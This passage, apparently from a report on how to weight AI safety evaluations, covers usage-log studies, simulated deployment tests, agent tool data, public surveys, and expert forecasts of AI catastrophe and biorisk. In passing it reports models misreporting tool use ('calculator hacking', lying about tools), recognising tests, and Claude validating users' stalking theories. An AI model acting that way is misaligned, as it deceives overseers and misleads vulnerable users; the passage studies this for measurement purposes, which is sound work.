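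7. Apply the definition of failure to a few known incidents, including one that developed over months and one in which an organization's procedures made a small error serious. If the definition would count them as passes, change it or add a different kind of test. Check harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything can get a perfect safety score.
8. Before cutting tests for a harm with few records, find out whether a safeguard is keeping it rare. Keep enough tests to notice if the safeguard stops working.
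9. Record how many tests the team ran for each harm, as well as how many failures it found. Keep the team's own findings separate from outside reports so that they don't add to the counts that set the next round's weights.
10. Reserve some tests for harms chosen without regard to the records. In the model that Ensign and colleagues used, officers who visited areas at random would eventually learn the true crime rates, while those who followed the records might never do so.

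## Using usage logs to find and count harms

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic store many of the conversations people have with their chatbots. These usage logs include harms that nobody reported, as well as conversations in which nothing went wrong. A provider can therefore estimate how often harm occurs without knowing how likely people are to report it. But outsiders can rarely see the logs, and the estimate depends on how well the AI model used to search the transcripts can recognise harm.

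### From conversations to a harm rate

Providers use AI models to read users' private conversations because there are millions of them, too many for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. The system takes a sample of conversations, has a model summarise each one without private details, and groups similar summaries. A model then gives each group a title and description. Analysts normally see only these titles and descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics were known, Clio sorted 94% into the right category.

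Clio can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, but it can miss rare ones because it protects privacy by discarding groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. In a sample of a million conversations, that minimum would hide any pattern found in fewer than 0.005% of them.

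A provider that already knows which harm it wants to count can have a model label each conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might disempower users by encouraging false beliefs or by making moral judgments or personal decisions for them.

1. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.
2. A small model discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
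3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment.
4. The researchers compared the models' decisions with human labels on a test set. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of the human rating, and the first screening had kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered.
5. They used Clio to group similar cases, then published percentages and general descriptions.

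### Why rare harms are hard to count

Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 conversations.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are right. If the provider published the share of flagged conversations as its harm rate, the figure would be about 11 times the true rate.

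A provider that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them:

**true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of harms caught − false alarm rate)**

Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the provider believed that rate was 0.9%, it would estimate a harm rate of 0.21%, and if it believed 1.1%, it would get a negative one. People would have to label about 40,000 harmless conversations to measure the false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

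Checking the flags is usually easier. A second classifier with the same error rates would keep 81 of the harmful conversations and only about 10 of the harmless ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if they are similar models. The check also doesn't find the 10 harmful conversations the first classifier missed. A person would have to read nearly 10,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one of them.

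These errors could matter a great deal in the disempowerment study, which found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. If a moderate case were mistakenly rated as severe in only one conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases. The study's confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for labelling mistakes.

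### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users showed signs of three problems.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

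ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people a week. These figures show how many people might be vulnerable to a bad response, but not how many got one. OpenAI did not publish the rate of bad responses in ordinary conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues had to rely on its difficult tests.

An evaluation team can still use the figures to decide which harms to cover. Emotional attachment affected about as many users as explicit suicidal planning, which would be hard to guess from lawsuits.

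Anthropic's study comes closer to measuring harm. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. In some of the conversations studied, Claude told users that it had "CONFIRMED" their theories about being stalked or spied on. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

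Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had led to actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, typically acting on them, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. One sign was regret at sending a message Claude had drafted. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

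About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so a team that divided its tests in proportion to use would run about 40% of them on a topic where this harm is rare.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to other conversations, so a team that looked for this harm only among disliked conversations would miss much of it. The risk also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes only from conversations users chose to rate. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed over that period, so even a provider's own logs can have a reporting bias.

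### Tests built from real conversations

Logs can also supply test cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

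They compared this method with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. The difficult prompts gave the correct direction only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Tests built from past incidents also rely on cases chosen because something went wrong, so they can show that a failure is possible but may be a poor guide to whether it is becoming more common.

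For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That forecast was hard to beat because nine of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for eight of the 11 that changed more.

In a retrospective simulation of the GPT-5.1 release, an automated review of the replies also found a problem that OpenAI was not yet tracking. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". This behaviour was fairly common, so finding it is only limited evidence that the method would find other problems.

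For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the real product. A test that replays conversations accurately can still give the wrong rate if the model's tools behave differently.

Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. A GPT-5.2 detector labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones. A model is therefore less likely to behave well only because it detects a test.

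Replaying old conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that no earlier model had.

Even for common harms, a single week of conversations, like the one in Anthropic's study, may not represent a whole year. The typical behaviour's rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this.

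Outside researchers can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of about three on average. For behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An outside team could reasonably use WildChat to set rough weights for a chatbot's tests, but it would need other data for an agent's tests.

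### What tools AI agents use

One source of data on agents is the tools that people install for them. A tool lets an agent do something outside the conversation, such as search a database or send an email. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein sorted the tools by function with a language model and estimated their popularity from download counts.

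Tools that let an agent change something, rather than just read or analyse it, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads of servers, the packages that contain the tools. The number of servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures measure exposure, so they can help interpret incident counts. If recorded incidents involving agents' payments had risen tenfold while the number of payment servers rose 34-fold, the records would not be evidence that each server had become more dangerous. The figures also give a team a reason to test payments before many incidents have occurred.

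Downloads are only a rough measure of use. A developer may install a tool and never run it, while a company may use a private tool thousands of times a day. Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. The data probably overstate the share of software tools, because developers are most likely to download tools this way.

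### Harms outside the logs

Many victims of AI harms never used the system that harmed them, so usage logs can miss what happened to them. For example, a log of the conversation in which a scammer wrote a script would not show who later lost money. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents involving generative AI harmed people who had not interacted with it. Among all AIID incidents, Richards and colleagues found harm to the public in 39% and to users in 35%, with some incidents in both groups. Both studies rely on public reports, which may favour visible victims such as celebrities in deepfakes.

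Harm to users can also happen after the conversation ends. A log may show that a chatbot called chest pain harmless, but not that the user had a heart attack the next day. To count such cases, researchers would have to link conversations to medical records, which would raise serious privacy problems.

A developer has no logs of what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Some companies keep logs but publish nothing. The published studies also leave out a lot of use. Clio's published usage figures and OpenAI's simulation both exclude business customers. OpenAI's simulation also excludes users who do not let the company use their data, and "Temporary Chats", which some people may choose when discussing the subjects they most want to keep private.

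A harm that is rare in one company's logs may be common in another's, because people use AI products for different things. Claude's users do a lot of programming, for example, while people may go to a companion app mainly for emotional support.

### Why bans and removals rise with detection

Companies' published counts of banned accounts and removed content tend to rise with spending on detection. Suppose 1,000 accounts abuse a chatbot every year. In the first year the company finds 20% of them and bans 200. It then buys a better detector, finds 60% and bans 600, so bans triple even though the amount of abuse is the same.

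A new detector such as Clio can add to the count of harms. Clio revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so the company could see the abuse only by comparing accounts. Anthropic then banned the accounts, and someone who looked only at the number of bans might have concluded that spam was getting worse.

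Tamkin and colleagues found that the older classifiers also flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unrestricted role-plays on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or with monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

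A company can check whether a rise in bans reflects more abuse or better detection by running its new detector on a random sample of last year's conversations. If the detector finds as much abuse in that sample as in a current one, the rise came from better detection. An evaluation team should ask for this comparison before giving a harm more weight because bans have gone up.

### Who defines and checks the numbers

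A provider that measures the harms of its own product decides what counts as a harm and whether to publish the results. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's responses by its own guidelines, and warns that its estimates of how many users are in distress may "change materially" as its definitions and methods develop. If a company narrowed its definition of a bad response, its reported harm rate would fall even if users got the same answers.

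The grading model often comes from the same company too. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models from four companies, and acknowledged that it might be "marking its own homework". A second judge, o3, ranked the models almost identically, but OpenAI made both judges. The ranking also closely matched Petri's for the 11 models that both covered, which is more reassuring because Petri is an auditing tool developed at Anthropic. But judges that rank models the same way can still be wrong about how often each model misbehaves.

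Both companies have published results that reflect badly on them, such as the 21-fold error and the high ratings for disempowering conversations. We do not know what other results they kept private, so provider studies may have their own publication bias.

Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but does not specify how to analyse the data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to monitor. One complained that incident monitoring was "so dependent on news coverage". The report describes these problems but offers few solutions.

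Shared definitions would allow comparisons between companies. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, while Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations. If each user had 20 conversations a week and each user at risk mentioned suicide in one of them, OpenAI's figure would be equivalent to 0.0075% of conversations. A common standard would have to specify the unit and the time period as well as the harm.

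Audits could address the conflict of interest more directly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes accrediting independent auditors and having insurers work with AI developers to track how policyholders use AI. Insurers have a reason to want accurate figures because they pay for some of the harm, though they may care less about victims who cannot make a claim.

Privacy is an obstacle to giving researchers the logs. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that logs may contain personal data a company cannot legally share without consent, and that contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. An auditor could avoid much of this problem by running its own classifier on the provider's computers and taking away only the totals. The auditor would also need to choose the sample itself, since a provider could otherwise leave out its most troublesome product. Sheahan and Carroll suggest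 that companies compare public collections of conversations with their private data and publish how closely the two agree. Researchers could then use the public data with a known margin of error.

### Surveys of the public

Surveys can reach people who have never used a chatbot, as well as customers of companies that publish no usage data. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 American adults. According to The Next Web (2026), 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. A team can use these figures to measure exposure without relying on a provider's data.

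Most surveys about AI ask for opinions, however. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a growing number of Americans see more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives. Someone can form that view from the news without having been harmed. To count victims, a survey has to ask respondents about specific events, for example whether anyone has used a fake voice to take money from them in the past year.

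This works best for common harms. If 2% of adults had lost money in this way, a survey the size of Pew's would find about 100 of them, enough for a useful estimate. If the true figure were 0.1%, it would find about five. If another 1% of respondents said yes by mistake, the survey would also pick up about 51 false reports. Classifiers have the same problem with rare harms. Follow-up interviews could remove some of the false reports, but five real cases would still be too few to show a trend.

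Researchers can find more cases of a rare harm by asking for them directly. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports from people affected and those close to them, such as parents and partners. The harms include death by suicide, which only someone else can report. People chose whether to take part, so the study cannot show how common these harms are. But it asked which chatbot people used and how their behaviour changed, which could help a team write realistic tests.

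## Using expert judgment and forecasts for harms with few records

Incident records, usage logs and surveys cover only harms that have already happened. But an evaluation team may have to decide whether to test for an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, which has never happened, or for fraud by a kind of AI agent that went on sale last month. Other harms are so rare that a database may contain no case for years. For all of these, the team has to ask people what they expect.

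Engineers in some industries can rely less on opinion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975. Its analysts split a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. This works when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. People use general-purpose AI systems in settings the developers never planned for, so nobody can list all the ways these systems might fail.

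Teams therefore turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting probability or severity judgments from specialists.

### Ways to collect and check judgments

In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions privately and explain their answers. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and each expert can revise their answers. They usually repeat this once or twice. Junior researchers can therefore disagree with famous professors without doing so in public, and anyone who misread a question can correct the mistake. A simple vote, like the one the software security group OWASP holds among practitioners, is quicker, but voters can't revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

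Delphi studies usually count every expert equally. Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers already know. Suppose two experts each answer 20 such questions with ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Anna's ranges contain 18 of the answers and Ben's contain 10, so Ben is overconfident. Anna then estimates the chance of a harm at 2% and Ben at 20%. A plain average is 11%, but if Anna gets 80% of the weight, the result is 5.6%. The organisers also reward narrow ranges, since anyone can capture every answer with very wide ones. The method works only if the known questions resemble the real one, because someone who can estimate last year's number of phishing complaints may know nothing about bioweapons.

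Organisers can also wait for the outcome and score each forecast. For yes-or-no questions, a common rule is

**Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²**

A forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. That forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

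Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 60% can expect an average score of 0.24 from forecasting 60%, and a worse 0.33 from forecasting 90%. A single score is weak evidence of skill, though, because events correctly forecast at 60% should fail to happen four times in ten.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

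For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once for a "business as usual" future with no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a future in which governments and organisations take cost-effective precautions. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

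| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

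"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system with the wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. The average severities of the five are so close that their order means little.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. With precautions, five still did: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

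These percentages are averages, so a few very high estimates can raise them a lot. If 90 experts say 5% and 10 say 80%, the average is 12.5%, more than double what most of the panel estimated. Saeri and colleagues report that experts did disagree sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

Experts may also have had very different events in mind. A $100 billion cyberattack and a worldwide breakdown of trust both count as catastrophic, but few people would call them equally bad. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. This left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss did not fit any level. They warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

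### Eighteen risks at 10%

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

**1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%**

The experts never made this forecast, and it is probably too high because the categories overlap. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a bioweapon, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and under competitive dynamics too if the developer had rushed the system's release. If the 18 risks were six catastrophes that each appeared three times on the list, the figure would fall to 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If all 18 were the same catastrophe, it would be 10%.

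Separate catastrophes can have a common cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and each risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it advances quickly but no chance if it advances slowly. Each risk still averages 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 49%.

Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which specify how one event changes the probability of another. But someone still has to estimate these effects, and experts find it hard to do this accurately.

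Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they caution that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. They also say their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Even if the outcomes are correlated, anyone who accepts the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has to put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 21.5% or higher. A team can reasonably cite the study as a reason to cover dangerous capabilities, but the difference between 21.5% and 16.6% is too uncertain to base weights on.

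### Where experts and incident counts differ

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts incidents into the same categories that the experts rated. An older snapshot put 35% of incidents under malicious use and 22% under failures and limitations of AI systems. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious incidents, or about 27% of all incidents. A newer page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Overview*, also puts malicious use ahead of failures and limitations.

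| Risk | Experts' chance of catastrophe | Incidents in the MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Few, since nearly all system failures involve a lack of capability or robustness |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Very few cyberattacks in recent years |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | At most three a year for all social, economic and environmental harms together |
| Fraud and scams | Not among the five most severe risks | About 27% of all incidents |

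Experts worried about AI systems being too capable, but most system failures on record involve systems that were not capable enough. Expert concern and incident records differ just as much for social and economic harms. The experts ranked competitive dynamics and power centralization among their top five risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative counted at most three incidents in any year for the whole social, economic and environmental category.

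The experts and the tracker can differ without either being wrong, because the tracker counts past events, whatever their size, while the experts judged how severe future harm might be. Fraud can be the most common AI harm on record even if a large cyberattack is a more serious danger. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence against the experts. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, nine out of ten such periods will pass without one on average.

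The counts for power centralization would probably stay low even if the experts were right about it, because a gradual shift of power has no specific date or obvious victim. The experts could also be wrong, and the tracker can't be used to check.

Comparing severity instead of counts would not resolve the question either, because people find severity hard to judge even after an event. The tracker and the Delphi study use similar five-level severity scales, both based partly on a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. But in a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers read the same reports about 10 incidents and rated the harm, and their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

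A fairer test would be to ask experts to predict what will be recorded, such as how many cyberattack incidents the AI Incident Database will add in 2027. Their accuracy would at least show how well they understand the harms that get reported.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

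They also predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems with laboratory experiments. Most thought this would happen after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025.

A later panel made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with AI models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and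 Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual rates amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. But a standard 95% interval for the AI group runs from about 1% to 13%, so the median forecast of 27% was too high even allowing for chance. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, but the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

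Experts thus underestimated how well AI would answer questions about virology and overestimated how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. A team that relied only on question-and-answer tests could easily have overestimated the danger from 2025 models. The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

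Parry and colleagues also analyzed separately the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions with known outcomes, which is a simple form of performance weighting. Their median forecast before the results was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. This gap is much smaller than the disagreement within the panel, where the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A range that wide would be grounds for abstaining under the rule that Mengesha and colleagues apply to incident estimates.

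### Forecasts that depend on a test result

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely a harm would be if something else happened first. When the condition is a test result, a team can use the forecast to judge how much that result should change its view of the risk. In the 2025 study, the median expert estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI would match the best virologists by early 2026.

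For one person's forecasts to be consistent, they have to satisfy

**overall risk = chance of a pass × risk if passed + chance of no pass × risk if not passed**

A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a model passes the test must think a pass has at most a 20% chance, because 20% × 1.5% equals 0.3%. That was consistent with the belief that a pass was years away. Once o3 had matched the virologists, the same forecaster should have raised their overall estimate to about 1.5%, unless the early result also changed their view of what the test measured.

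The later panel's answers suggest that many experts would not have changed their forecasts that much. Parry and colleagues surveyed this panel after o3's result, and its median forecast was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels were different, but the later question also included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, which should have raised the forecast. People who had expected no model to pass the test until 2030 may have decided that the test was easier than they had thought. A team should therefore ask its experts again after a model passes a test, instead of relying on their earlier forecasts.

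Parry and colleagues also asked people how likely they would consider a major outbreak after seeing different results from a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Such forecasts can help a team decide whether an expensive trial is worth the money. If experts would give almost the same forecast whatever the result, the team could spend the money on a different test.

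Passing a test is only evidence that a model is dangerous. Training a model to fail the virology questions would lower its score without reducing the risk if the model could still guide someone through the laboratory work.

Conditional forecasts can also cover safeguards. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also blocked jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. A portfolio that tests a model's knowledge of biology should therefore also test whether jailbreaks still work. The safeguards also included keeping models' weights private, so the forecast gives little reason to expect the same reduction for models that anyone can download.

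### Shared news, volunteers and unscored forecasts

Experts read the same news as everyone else, so a panel could bring back the bias that a team was trying to avoid. The MIT tracker is partial evidence against this, since a panel that repeated the news about incidents would probably have put fraud near the top. But experts also read a lot of speculation about future dangers, and the same arguments may have influenced all of them.

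If experts share their mistakes, adding more of them helps less than one might expect. When the errors of *n* experts are correlated, their average is only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent experts:

**equivalent number of independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)**

About 120 people in the Delphi study rated dangerous capabilities. If the correlation between their errors were 0.2, their average would be about as accurate as that of five independent experts. The study's interval of 16.9% to 26.4% does not account for this correlation, because it measures only how much the average would vary if the study had asked a different set of similar people.

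Organisers can reduce shared errors by recruiting people who see harms that don't reach the news, such as fraud investigators, hospital safety staff and people who handle complaints at chatbot companies. Only nine members of the Delphi panel said they worked for a frontier AI company, so probably few of the panel have seen private usage logs.

Panels also consist of volunteers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through the two channels they could track, and 163 completed the survey. Others put themselves forward. Of those who gave their region, 79% were in Europe or North America and only two were in Africa. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts, especially about their own fields. They also cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

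The ranking may be unreliable because not everyone rated every risk. The 34 people who rated environmental harm may have exaggerated more, or less, than the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities. If everyone had rated every risk, it would be convincing to argue that the ranking could be right even if every percentage was too high.

Another question in the study offers a better check, because all 272 experts could choose from the full list. When they picked the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose power centralization, the two most common choices. Both also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th for severity. A team that covered only the ten most severe risks would leave out one of the experts' top ten concerns, so it should look at both lists before it drops a harm.

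The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can yet score the forecasts that matter most. The Delphi study's five-year period ends in September 2030, and even then, one outcome will be weak evidence of how accurate forecasts of rare events are. If one person gives an epidemic in 2028 a 0.3% chance, another gives it 1.5%, and no epidemic happens, their Brier scores will differ by about 0.0002.

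Forecasters can be asked some questions that will be answered sooner, and their accuracy on those gives some indication of how far to trust them. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats the link between short-term and longer-term accuracy as an open question, which the institute hopes to study as more answers arrive by 2030.

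Organisers can also ask panelists to predict each other's answers, and can score those predictions immediately. But people can be very good at predicting a group's opinions even when the group is wrong. The answers are also easy to misread. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, because a reader found an error involving a question of this kind.

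An evaluation team can build a scored record much faster, because it gets test results within days or weeks. Before each round of tests, it can ask every specialist to write down how often the model will fail on each harm, then compare the answers with the results. After a few rounds, it will know who tends to be overconfident and can give those people less weight when it asks about harms it cannot test. Some of the questions should cover trials with real users, since the virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial were the least accurate even though they knew the subject best.

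## Dividing evaluation effort using several kinds of evidence

Incident records, usage data and expert judgments often suggest different priorities, but a team has only one budget to divide. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open problem how to combine test results, historical records and expert estimates. The closest real example is a ranking of security risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published in August 2026.

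### How OWASP combined a vote with incident data

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the security risks of software built on large language models (LLMs). Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgment. The 2026 edition is the first to check that judgment against incident data, according to OWASP (2026).

Lambros and Wilson (2026), two of the project's leaders, describe the method in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. About 29 practitioners scored the importance of 20 candidate risks. For the incident data, the project collected 7,714 records, mostly from public databases of software vulnerabilities and some from AIAAIC. Language models sorted 6,639 of them by risk, and a statistical model corrected the counts for estimated sorting errors.

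Nobody can average a rank and an incident rate directly, so Lambros and Wilson converted both to z-scores, which give the number of standard deviations a risk lies above or below the average. They then combined the two:

**blended score = 0.75 × vote z-score + 0.25 × incident z-score**

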